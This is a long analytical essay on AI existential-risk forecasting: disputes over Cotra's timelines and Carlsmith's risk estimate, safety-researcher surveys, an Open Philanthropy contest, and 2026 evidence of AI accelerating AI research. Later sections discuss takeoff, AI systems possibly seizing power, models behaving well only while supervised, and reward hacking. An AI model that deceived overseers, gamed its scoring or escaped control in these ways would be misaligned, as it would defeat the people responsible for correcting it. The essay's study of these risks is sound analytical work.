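Cotra's report of who criticized her is better evidence than her guesses about her motives, because people can observe their surroundings more reliably than the causes of their beliefs. One-sided criticism can mislead even when every argument is sound. Suppose there are three good arguments for earlier dates and three equally good ones for later dates, each of which should change the odds by a factor of 1.5. Hearing all six would leave someone's odds unchanged, but hearing only the three for earlier dates would multiply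 their odds of an early date by 1.5³, or about 3.4, slightly more than the factor of three in Cotra's revision.

But this would have misled Cotra only if the missing arguments were good. Outsiders have mostly predicted slower AI progress than actually occurred, and the measured growth of effective compute was far faster than she had assumed. Her circle's influence may have been one-sided, but it mostly made her view of the speed of progress more accurate.

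### Bensinger's objection to the 5%

Carlsmith (2021) presented his findings in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 28 April 2021. He wrote that the report gave his own rough and unstable views and did not speak for Open Philanthropy. Two days later, Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected that the 5% estimate was overconfident. It meant that Carlsmith was about 95% sure there would be no existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI before 2070, which Bensinger called "an awful lot of confidence". He asked what evidence could raise the estimate above about 6% if the evidence available in 2021 couldn't.

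He also complained more broadly that effective altruists kept understating AI risk in public. In 2017 he had criticized 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, for treating 1% to 10% as the credible range for the probability of a severe catastrophe. He predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading groups would put the probability above 10%.

Bensinger thought people understated the risk because they worried about looking like crackpots. In his account, someone starts with a reasonable sense that the risk is, say, 25% or 70%, then looks for a way to justify a figure between 1% and 10%, which lets them say that disaster is unlikely but well worth preventing. He said he had no idea whether Carlsmith had done this, so his testimony is about a habit in the movement and not directly about the report.

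Carlsmith replied that 5% might be too low, but that at times it seemed too high. He thought being 95% sure that a particular disaster won't happen could be reasonable, depending on the arguments for expecting it. He would raise his estimate if his reasons for hope, such as the chance of warning shots or the incentives not to deploy destructive systems, looked weaker, or if a body of experts as established as climate scientists, with models as good, agreed on a higher figure. He had consulted several safety specialists, and their views didn't fit Bensinger's description of the field. He recognized that people can give low numbers to avoid looking alarmist and high ones to be on the safe side. He had tried to avoid both biases, but said they were hard to eliminate.

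The reply also suggests that other people may have influenced Carlsmith in a less embarrassing way. In it, he named the published estimates that came to mind first. The philosopher Toby Ord had given 10% by 2100, and two surveys, one of AI researchers and one of people at a 2008 conference on global risks, had medians of 5%. An estimate of 5% may seem natural to someone who has seen these numbers, even if they aren't trying to look respectable.

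Carlsmith later explained that he raised his estimate because the original implied more confidence in safety than he expected to feel. This closely resembles Bensinger's objection, though Carlsmith may have reached the conclusion on his own. Soares also told him that the number was too low, and went through the premises one at a time in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. If Bensinger and Soares changed Carlsmith's mind, they did so with reasons that anyone can examine.

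### What safety researchers said in surveys

After another participant in the discussion offered to bet that Bensinger's claim about researchers was wrong, Bensinger ran a survey to test it. Bensinger (2021), in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, reports that 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) gave more than a 10% chance that the future would be drastically worse for lack of technical safety research. He had predicted at least 80%. He thought the field had partly changed since 2017 but acknowledged that the result cast doubt on his original claim.

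His other question asked for the probability that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%, six times Carlsmith's estimate. But an earlier survey of safety and governance researchers, run in August 2020, had produced much lower numbers (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*). One of the people who ran it reported those numbers in the forum discussion of Bensinger's survey, *Existential risk from AI survey results*.

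| | Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | Bensinger, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| People asked | 135 | about 117 |
| Replies | 75 | 44 |
| Median risk, with no deadline | 10% | 30% |
| Mean risk, with no deadline | 23% | 40% |
| Median risk within 50 years | 5% | not asked |
| Respondents at MIRI, among those who named an employer | 1 of 43 | 5 of 27 |

The survey's 50-year figure is the best available comparison for Carlsmith's, because 50 years from August 2020 is 2070, the deadline he used. The median was 5%, the same as his published figure. The survey's question covered misuse of AI as well as the loss of control he was writing about, so the typical respondent may have been less worried than he was about loss of control. The mean was 12%, so some respondents were much more worried. This is strong evidence against the idea that he published 5% while his peers all privately held a much higher figure.

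The design of both surveys may have biased their results. MIRI staff gave a median answer of 70% to Bensinger's question about unintended behaviour, which raised his overall result. But even without them and the people who named no employer, the median was 26%, so MIRI accounts for only a small part of the gap. Respondents knew that Bensinger thought the risk was high, and some had probably read his argument with Carlsmith. He also received some respondents' names, which he removed before publishing the data. Clarke and colleagues offered respondents fourteen answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which Bensinger thought might have made low answers seem more normal.

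One commenter in the same discussion pointed out a problem with the theory that people give lower estimates in public. If that were the main reason public estimates had been low, earlier anonymous surveys should have produced higher ones, but three of them had given notably lower figures than Bensinger's.

Another commenter reported unintentionally lowering their estimates under social pressure. In two conversations with people likely to be put off by high numbers, they gave lower chances of transformative AI within ten years than they usually would, and only noticed afterwards. They also felt uneasy about answering 65% in the 2020 survey when they expected colleagues they respected to say 10%, but they gave that answer anyway.

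Social pressure can also affect who shares an estimate. If people with high estimates mostly keep them to themselves, the published average can be too low even if everyone who publishes is honest. Recruitment pushes the average up, because people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to work on AI safety. If everyone starts with an unbiased but imprecise estimate and those with the highest estimates join the field, its average will be too high. But if some people are quicker to notice danger, they will join early and their higher estimates may be right.

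### Yudkowsky's charge against the foundation

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) made a more serious accusation, which he invited people to refute. He believed that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in Oxford had reached long timelines and low risk estimates through invalid reasoning, promoted these views over better ones, and used them to decide funding. His examples were Cotra's median timeline of thirty years and Carlsmith's 5% risk estimate. He recalled staff telling him in person that these represented the foundation's view and would affect whether MIRI, the institute he co-founded, got a grant.

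He thought the staff were earnest but had not understood how hard it is to keep beliefs about AI free from "what plays well with our funders and friends". He set a demanding test for replies, which had to show that, before ChatGPT, people with shorter timelines or risk estimates above 10% had controlled large amounts of money or publicity. Tolerating dissent in discussions would not count, and neither would conceding a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He compared that concession to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship granting a 10% chance that it will sink within a week, while someone else tries to get the passengers into lifeboats.

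William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of effective altruism's founders, replied to Yudkowsky that Ord's median forecast for AGI in 2017 had been fifteen years away. Ord then described an exercise he ran that year at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which eight researchers each drew a curve of their probability of AGI over time without seeing the others' curves. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value, 2034, was far earlier than Yudkowsky had supposed, and the institute was as central to Oxford's effective altruists as any.

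Ord's numbers are evidence against the claim that Oxford believed in long timelines, but they do little to refute the respectability explanation. They show that a group of well-known researchers privately expected AGI sixteen years before the median date that the movement's largest funder published in 2020. The two forecasts came from different people and concerned somewhat different milestones, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone hid a belief. It does suggest that readers of published forecasts got a later date than they would have got by asking around. MacAskill also had the impression that people close to the foundation generally expected AI sooner than the date in Cotra's report.

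One recollection suggests that some people deliberately kept quiet about short timelines. Under the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter described a confidential talk in 2018, given by about two people who worked closely with the foundation or advised it. The commenter recalled that the speakers took short timelines seriously but wanted this kept secret, because they feared that others would conclude AI was important and join the race to build it without also concluding that it was dangerous. Such secrecy would have made published views look milder, as concern for respectability would, though the motive was different.

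One commenter who knew the foundation's staff wrote that many of them had put the risk above 10% and the median date less than thirty years away. The commenter had the impression that most of the foundation's AI safety money was aimed at scenarios with short timelines and high risk, because staff thought they could do more good there. The commenter, who had found Carlsmith's report silly, also believed that most people making these grants had higher estimates than Carlsmith. Karnofsky's 2016 statement supports the part about dates. He wrote that seeing at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years was important to how highly the foundation ranked the cause.

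Another commenter, who said they had some non-public knowledge of the foundation, thought its 2020 position could fairly be summarized as a thirty-year median and about a 10% risk of ruin. But they doubted that this had much effect on technical grants, for the same reason. They also recalled that when they worked at a research centre the foundation funded, a foundation staff member refused to give them an opinion because grantees might adopt it. This suggests that the foundation didn't want grantees to repeat its views. Grantees could still guess what the foundation believed from its published reports, and Yudkowsky argued in the same exchanges that researchers know which conclusions suit their funders.

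These recollections are several years old, and some come from people with friends at the foundation or past funding from it. Nobody in the argument broke down the grants by the scenario they were meant for, which would have been much better evidence. On balance, the replies make it unlikely that funding depended on long timelines as heavily as Yudkowsky claimed, but they are weaker evidence about how the beliefs arose.

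The foundation's best-known estimate of the risk, Carlsmith's, may have been lower than what most of the staff who made AI grants believed. A member of its AI governance staff later described a similar gap in their own views. Since 2010, their own reasoning had suggested that superintelligence built under anything like present conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone, but they were more agnostic after giving weight to other people's opinions and to comparable cases from the past. They thought their difference with Yudkowsky was less about what they dared to say than about how confident anyone can be about poorly understood technology. People who deliberately defer to others in this way will publish milder numbers than they would reach by their own reasoning, even if nobody pressures them.

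Cotra's date, at least, is hard to explain as an attempt to please respectable opinion, because a later date would have been safer from mockery. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median of about 2061 for a somewhat harder milestone, and superforecasters in 2022 expected far slower progress than she had.

### The 2023 contest

One participant in the argument cited a contest as proof of the foundation's bias. The participant wrote that the foundation had asked people to change its views and then predictably gave all the prize money to entries that argued for longer timelines and lower risk, a claim that is easier to check than most.

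*Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered $225,000 for essays on either of two questions: how likely AGI was by 2043, and how likely humanity was to suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI if someone developed it by 2070. The judges, all foundation employees, gave two thirds of the weight to whether an essay changed their beliefs and one third to whether it clarified the concepts. Their initial estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to 50% for such a catastrophe.

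*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winners from 135 entries. One of the two first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years. The other five winners were about risk. One argued that, by default, an AI system has less than a 1% chance of deceiving its developers about its aims, and another that systems trained to imitate people are probably safe. The foundation separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the tournament in which superforecasters had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. Schukraft described the winners as more sceptical of the risk than the judges were, so the claim that the prizes leaned towards scepticism is correct.

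Hobbhahn had entered an essay on the other side, which criticized Cotra's model and argued for shorter timelines. The judges passed it over, although it had identified what turned out to be her largest error.

Schukraft said that the winning essays had not changed the judges' views very much. He also said it was no surprise that the winners were less worried than the judges, because the foundation had wanted the best challenges to its views. That explanation is reasonable if most people who disagree with the foundation think it worries too much, which is true of the world at large. It is weaker for a panel whose members' estimates ranged from 5% to 50%, because an argument for 80% would have challenged all of them.

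How suspicious the result looks depends on what share of the good entries were sceptical. If half were, and the judges chose without regard to direction, the chance of six sceptical winners was 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If four in five were, it was 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Nobody has published the proportion. Judges can also reward an essay for stating a view clearly without accepting it, and the foundation warned that the judges had not endorsed every conclusion.

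Thorstad, the philosopher who had once put the risk at one in five million, thought the contest's judges were too close to people who feared AI, the opposite of the complaint from Yudkowsky's side. He told Schukraft and Favaloro that effective altruists had strong and unusual views about AI, and that judges from a single foundation would probably reinforce those views. He wanted a panel made up mostly of outside experts. Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink but replied that outsiders could not say what had changed the foundation's mind.

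The published estimates are more informative than the prizes. Carlsmith's 2021 figures imply about an 8% risk if APS systems become feasible, which is near the bottom of the judges' range. Cotra's 2022 forecast of 50% by 2040 is higher than any judge's figure for 2043, although she was forecasting an easier milestone than AGI. So neither author was simply repeating a number that everyone at the foundation shared. But the judges included global health staff and gave their estimates after ChatGPT's release, so those estimates can't show what the AI staff believed in 2021.

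### Did Cotra start from her conclusion?

In a 2026 Astral Codex Ten article, Alexander blamed Cotra's late date mostly on one bad input, the speed of algorithmic progress. A commenter suggested that social pressure and the general mood had more or less fixed the answer in advance, so that if Cotra had got that input right, she would have adjusted others until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter thought the same might explain Carlsmith's 5%. They suspected the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not deliberate deception.

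The commenter's evidence was that both authors later revised their forecasts in the same direction as the opinion around them. Cotra had said her revision came mainly from thinking and conversation, so there was no clear reason for it to match the shift in general opinion. But the commenter also pointed out that both revisions came before ChatGPT, which had changed general opinion more than anything else.

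Alexander replied that he had taken the idea seriously and found it less convincing the more he looked. He said Cotra had little choice of figure for algorithmic progress because she had relied on the only study that existed, and that her other inputs were more or less right. She had rounded the study's figure towards slower progress, but rounding it the other way would still have given a date much too late. He added that anyone can attribute any claim to social pressure.

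Cotra had slightly more choice than he said. In a passage of her report that a commenter quoted under the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's post, she also mentions a 2013 study of progress in six fields. Christiano thought it suggested that the computation needed for a given result halved every 13 to 36 months. The newer study gave 16 months, and similar data on an older kind of optimization software gave 13. Cotra settled on two to three years, at the slow end of all this evidence. That choice accounts for a little under half of the effect of her algorithmic error. Bias could therefore have mattered, but no study available in 2020 supported a halving time short enough to eliminate the rest of the error.

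The commenter's argument was stronger for the rest of the model. In 2022 Cotra found several ways to reach earlier dates without changing her figure for algorithms, so she could have reached them in 2020 too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, reportedly put his own values into her framework and got a median of about 2030. If the model can give 2030 or 2050 depending on the user's judgment, using it doesn't prevent the user's wish for a particular answer from affecting the result. Kokotajlo, however, recalled that working with the model had changed his intuitions and that he hadn't chosen the date first. He agreed that people in general tend to fit models to what they already believe.

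The flexibility of Cotra's model shows that she could have worked backwards from a date, but not that she did. If she had, her inputs should tend to err in the direction that suited her. Of the four that later data can check, the price of computation, the speed of algorithmic progress and the growth of training runs erred towards later dates, while her assumption of a $1 billion training run by 2025 erred towards earlier ones. Four coin tosses split 3–1 or 4–0, in either direction, 62.5% of the time. The algorithmic error was by far the largest, but it is only one error, and the commenter conceded that the social explanation was worryingly hard to disprove.

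### When peer influence is also evidence

A belief may spread through a social circle because it is true, since people often learn from their friends. Shulman and Christiano, who helped Cotra develop her most important argument, belonged to the circle that pressed her towards earlier dates, but they also knew more about the subject than most of her potential critics. Readers can check an argument without knowing whether it came from a friend.

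A bare number from a friend is different, because its value depends on how the friend arrived at it. Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If n people give equally reliable estimates and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, the average is only as good as one based on this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation r were 0.5, Bensinger's 44 respondents would count as just under two independent ones, and asking a thousand more people from the same circle would never bring the total above two. Nobody has measured r for AI safety researchers, but they read the same forums, know one another and work at a handful of organizations, so it can't be small. A consensus among them that the risk is 30%, or 5%, is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if their views were independent.

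Cotra gave arguments for her revision, and measurements of AI progress have since supported its direction. Whether her friends made her more willing to accept an earlier date now matters little for judging the date. Possible social pressure matters more for judging Carlsmith's revision, because no measurement has tested his estimate of the risk, and the surveys mostly show that some respected colleagues put it at 5% and others at 70%. Whether his higher estimate is right depends on how hard alignment is and how well people correct failures, and his colleagues' worry is only weak evidence about either.

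## Less time to prepare and gradual progress: the first two premises

The first two premises of moderate optimism were that people probably have decades to prepare (premise A) and that progress is gradual (premise B). Both are easier to test now than when the four authors relied on them, because forecasters have kept revising their dates since 2022 and outside researchers began in 2026 to measure how much AI speeds up its own development.

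### Where the forecasts stand

Cotra now places the main milestones in the early 2030s or sooner. In October 2025 she told Wiblin (2026), in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, that she expected AI to beat the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. By early 2026 her median for "AI research parity" was early 2030, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Parity is the point at which a leading AI company would be better off firing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. Her median for parity across everything needed to produce AI, including physical work such as making chips, was mid-2032. That milestone comes closest to what she called transformative AI in 2020, so her median has moved about 18 years earlier in six years.

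Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post, has revised his forecast in both directions. At the start of 2025 he gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains that he cut this to 15% in August because much larger training runs had not produced the jump he thought possible. By March 2026 he was back at about 26%, so the cut was not the start of a trend. Several new models had beaten his expectations, and he had watched AI agents complete software projects that would take a person months or years.

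The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its view more abruptly. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project used three methods to estimate when AI could replace a leading company's programmers. Its favourite starts from the speedup that AI gives programmers and assumes that the part above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current speedup at 2, the speedup at full replacement at 20 and the doubling time at five months:

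5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

This gives a date in spring 2028. The other methods, based on revenue and METR's time horizons, gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecast again, predicting that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected this sooner than his colleagues did, had given only a 50% chance before 2029.

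| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | Median about 2050 |
| Cotra | August 2022 | Transformative AI | Median about 2040 |
| Cotra | Early 2026 | AI research parity | Median early 2030 |
| Cotra | Early 2026 | AI production parity | Median mid-2032 |
| Greenblatt | Early 2025 | Full automation of AI research | 25% by the start of 2029, 50% by 2033 |
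| Greenblatt | August 2025 | Full automation of AI research | 15% by the start of 2029, 45% by 2033 |
| Greenblatt | March 2026 | Full automation of AI research | About 26% by the start of 2029 |
| Greenblatt | March 2026 | AI research parity | Median early 2031 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

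In their November forecasts, Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development. They published the forecasts in a hurry and said that METR's new study of research at Anthropic had influenced them more than anything else. Their simple extrapolations give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but several use Anthropic's own figures, so the agreement between them adds little evidence. The agreement between methods in August was not strong evidence either.

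Premise A now rests on a minority chance of a long wait. In August, Halstead still gave a 20% chance that AI would be unable to replace programmers by January 2035, and the news since then has probably lowered that. Greenblatt's median for AI that can do all the industrial and military work people do was late 2034, which leaves even odds of a later date. A forecaster who accepts these numbers can't count on having a decade to prepare, though it remains possible. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but they answered before any of this evidence existed.

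### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) prompted the changes to these forecasts. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal benchmark results, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

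The estimated speedup is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster the researchers themselves must be working if AI really has doubled the pace. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all the extra speed. With the growth rates that Epoch AI measured, 3.6-fold a year for computation and 3-fold for algorithms, algorithmic progress would have to become about 3.2 times as fast:

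(2 × (log 3.6 + log 3) − log 3.6) / log 3 ≈ 3.2

Cotra used a speed-up of two to three times. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and if computation and labour matter equally, progress in algorithms is proportional to the square root of labour. Going two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour. She raised the labour figure to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. A tenfold gain means that each researcher has, in effect, ten days of work for every calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, since they would get in each other's way.

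Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold, which Cotra found surprisingly close to her figure, but this confirms it only weakly. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. Estimates from earlier in the year also varied widely. The AI Futures Project cites an average estimate of fourfold from Anthropic's staff in April, and a METR study of programmers that found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its own figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

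The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short notes opened in 2024, offered a different explanation for the doubling. OpenAI accounted for most of the acceleration in leading models in 2024, which came with training them to reason at length. Anthropic's models did not accelerate that year, but their pace of improvement rose by a similar factor in late 2025. Each company therefore doubled its pace once, at different times, and the industry's leading edge is not moving four times as fast as before 2024. Anthropic may simply have benefited from the new training methods a year later. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's acceleration, because they were not good enough then.

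This fits the drop to 1.4 times when METR included other companies. It is harder to reconcile with METR's view that AI help matters more now than it did in late 2025, when other causes probably played a larger part. METR's reasons for that view are redacted, so outsiders can't check them. AI is probably greatly speeding up research at Anthropic, but the public evidence doesn't establish Cotra's factor of ten.

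### What "gradual" can mean

Premise B can mean three things. Progress can be smooth in *inputs*, with computing power and spending growing steadily. It can be smooth in *capability*, with each model somewhat better than the last. It can also be slow in *calendar time*, with years between the first serious failures and systems that could cause a catastrophe. Cotra's 2020 model was mainly about inputs, but moderate optimism depends on progress being slow in calendar time, because people take weeks or years to correct mistakes.

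The inputs have behaved roughly as premise B predicts. Computation in the largest training runs has grown at a fairly steady rate, and the acceleration that METR measured did not come from a sudden surge in computation.

Overall capability has also risen without jumping from modest to overwhelming in a single model, although the pace changed around 2024 and Anthropic's changed again in late 2025. But averages can hide large jumps in particular skills. Greenblatt had expected AI to manage software tasks about four times as long as METR's if the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. By March 2026 he thought the ratio was about 20, and plausibly more than 100. He estimated that AI could complete about half of such tasks even when they would take a person somewhere between a month and several years.

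He explains how a steady improvement can have a sudden effect. On these tasks, an AI system can write its own tests and keep revising its work until the work passes. Long projects fail when the system misses many of its mistakes, but once it can notice and fix nearly all of them, a project ten times as long is hardly any harder. A small gain in reliability then greatly increases the amount of work it can finish.

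In calendar time, the forecasts look much less gradual. Davidson's 2023 model had a takeoff of about three years. Cotra told Wiblin that there might be only 12 months between automated AI research and a superintelligence that people could not control. Greenblatt's median estimate was about 1.75 years from research parity to AI that beats top experts at almost everything, assuming parity comes before 2035.

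Subtracting one published median from another can easily overstate these gaps. Greenblatt's medians for the two milestones are about 3.5 years apart, twice the gap he expects. Each step has a small chance of taking a very long time, and these chances add up, which pushes the later median back. He also expects a shorter gap if parity comes early. The futures with the least time to prepare therefore tend to have the fastest takeoff, so premises A and B are likely to fail together.

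### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

How long takeoff lasts depends largely on whether AI research keeps speeding up once AI does it. Davidson and others at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined this in 2025 for the case in which nobody adds any chips. The outcome depends on a number r, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the labour available for more research. The time each doubling takes, divided by the time the previous one took, is then:

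2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r is 2, each takes about 71% as long as the last, so after a doubling that takes six months, the next three take about 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months. If r is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows. In 2025, Davidson and a colleague guessed that such a process had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

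METR's findings are more informative about some parts of this loop than others. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards earlier dates and moderately towards an intelligence explosion, an acceleration that continues until it produces superintelligence. In the first version of that post, he reasoned that better models had added much more research labour than he expected, and that research had sped up about twofold without running short of computers for experiments, which rules out the strictest views of how computing power limits research. But the shortage could still come later, and some algorithms may work only at larger scales, which researchers can't reach without more chips. He still considered an intelligence explosion far from inevitable.

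According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottlenecks or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This finding covers what the team could observe at one company, and a limit that appears only at three or four times the old pace would not have shown up yet.

The 2026 evidence therefore weakens the case for moderate optimism more than Cotra's 2022 revision did, because an acceleration driven by AI weakens premise B as well as premise A.

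### How smooth progress can outrun correction

AI that improves gradually can still get ahead of the people trying to correct it if it advances far enough between the moment something goes wrong and the moment they act. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives an idea of the delay. On 5 November, it concluded that the models Anthropic had almost four months earlier, on 15 July, posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

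That took 16 weeks, with unusually good access and a cooperative company. At twice the old pace, AI advances as much in 16 weeks as it used to in 32. At ten times the old pace, it would advance by about three years' worth in that time, and a careful review would describe systems as outdated as those of 2023 are today. This could happen even if capabilities improved smoothly. Governments and companies would also need time to agree on a response to the findings and carry it out.

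Automated reviews could shorten the delay, since AI can speed up testing as well as research. That would help only if people trusted the results enough to act on them quickly.

### From earlier dates to higher risk

Certainty that APS systems would arrive by 2070 could have raised Carlsmith's 2021 total only to 7.9%. For earlier dates to do more than that, a lack of time has to make his later premises more likely. Suppose it raised two of them from 40% to 50%, the one about alignment being much harder and the one about humanity permanently losing control. The total would become:

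80% × 50% × 65% × 50% × 95% ≈ 12%

A moderate optimist can accept a total of 12%. If the same two premises rose to 80%, the total would be about 32%, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a good outcome is much more likely than not. The effect of earlier dates therefore depends on how much safety work needs calendar time.

The obvious worry is lost research time. A field that doubles in size every five years does only about 5% of its 2020–2050 work by 2030, so transformative AI in that year would arrive before almost all the research people had counted on. But this assumes that the field grows at the same rate regardless of AI progress. If researchers and money arrive because advanced AI looks close, much of the work will happen earlier too.

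Other preparations are harder to bring forward. Cotra mentioned vaccine factories, stockpiles of protective equipment, and the years it takes for an idea like a US–China treaty to become familiar. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that people can't always rely on later AI systems to solve the problems of rapid progress, such as new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracy.

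Companies in a close race have reasons to skip tests, but an early race isn't necessarily worse than a later one, since a race in 2045 might involve more companies and cheaper chips. A fast takeoff matters more, because it can turn a lead of a few months into an enormous advantage. Lifland and colleagues add that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe.

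Karnofsky gave reasons why earlier dates might also help. In a series of posts beginning in 2022, he practised what he called *nearcasting*, which meant assuming that someone would soon develop transformative AI in a world much like the present one, and asking what the developer and others should do. Under that assumption, safety researchers can try their methods on systems similar to the ones they worry about. Someone who studied GPT-3 in 2020 to prepare for the AI of 2050 couldn't count on that similarity, because developers might have replaced the whole approach by then.

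This advantage depends on the first dangerous models resembling the ones people studied, so early arrival helps most when takeoff is slow. If AI systems carry out ten years of redesign in one year, the first dangerous models could differ greatly from those studied, even if they arrive soon.

Karnofsky's "Success without dignity" (2023) describes how people might avoid catastrophe partly by luck, without becoming much more competent. In his story, fairly simple methods are enough to make AI systems of roughly human ability behave well. Developers then use many copies of these systems for alignment research, security and monitoring before building anything much more capable. Cotra had raised a similar hope in her 2022 update.

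The value of this help depends on what limits safety research. If labour is the only limit, a year at ten times the speed is worth ten ordinary years. If experiments matter as much as labour, as in Cotra's calculation for AI research, that year is worth only about three (the square root of ten). If the work mostly has to wait for people to judge the results, the year is worth little more than one ordinary year.

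The plan also needs AI to become good at safety research before it becomes dangerous. Greenblatt has tried to automate small safety projects and found that AI could do relatively straightforward pieces of work that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. He expected it to manage many weeks of well-specified research soon. The main obstacle was poor judgment, since the systems made bad choices or rated poor results as good. AI is furthest ahead on work that is easy to check, but it is very hard to check whether a model would stay honest if it had the chance to seize power. Cotra therefore fears that AI could speed up capability research while remaining of little use for safety.

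Developers would also have to trust the help they got. In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, Cotra describes two ways this can go wrong. People can check everything the AI does, which slows the work, or they can stop checking and give it the power to take over. Companies would also have to assign enough AI labour to safety while their rivals used theirs to get ahead. When Cotra gave the interview, no company had committed to a specific share of its AI labour.

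Earlier dates alone are therefore a fairly weak reason to raise the conditional risk, since extra effort and more familiar systems can make up for some of the lost years. A short takeoff is a much stronger reason, because it leaves little time for AI to help with safety and soon makes the systems unfamiliar. Cotra wants much longer than 12 months for takeoff. She thinks that will probably require companies and governments to coordinate, moving through the last levels of capability far more slowly than they otherwise would and doing the safety work for each level before building the next.

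## Alignment methods, early warnings and the response to them: the other three premises

A short takeoff would be much less dangerous if AI systems reliably pursued the aims their developers intended. Premise C of moderate optimism is that methods based on present-day machine learning can achieve this. If they fall short, the view relies on failures being early and limited (premise D), and on developers and governments responding to them (premise E). In 2022, when Cotra and Carlsmith published their revisions, no AI agent could work unsupervised for hours, so there was little evidence to test these premises against. By late 2026 companies were using such agents every day, and some agents had misbehaved on the open internet.

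### What good behaviour under supervision proves

Anyone who uses a chatbot sees some evidence for premise C. OpenAI's language models became far better at following instructions between GPT-1 in 2018 and GPT-5 in 2025. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that this took no breakthrough in alignment. OpenAI released models, found problems and corrected them in later versions, much as engineers made cars and planes safer. Millions of people now use AI in situations that never appeared in its training data, and they rarely if ever catch a system plotting to kill everyone.

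Barnett and colleagues founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Their essay answers "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares that compares AI training to evolution. Nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would love ice cream, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the wants of a trained AI are as hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, which holds very little information compared with the brain and nothing a person learns during life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly, and they think it works more like upbringing. For example, a child who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

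Moderate optimists accept that models sometimes misbehave, but they expect the serious risks to resemble failures people have already seen, such as flattering the user or *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in how developers score a task.

Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to a model's friendliness, because its developers trained it until it acted friendly. If a model with the intended aims and one that aims only to avoid getting caught would behave equally well under supervision, then no amount of good behaviour under supervision is evidence for one over the other. Barnett and colleagues answer that a coworker's homemade cookies could also be a plot to poison the office, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

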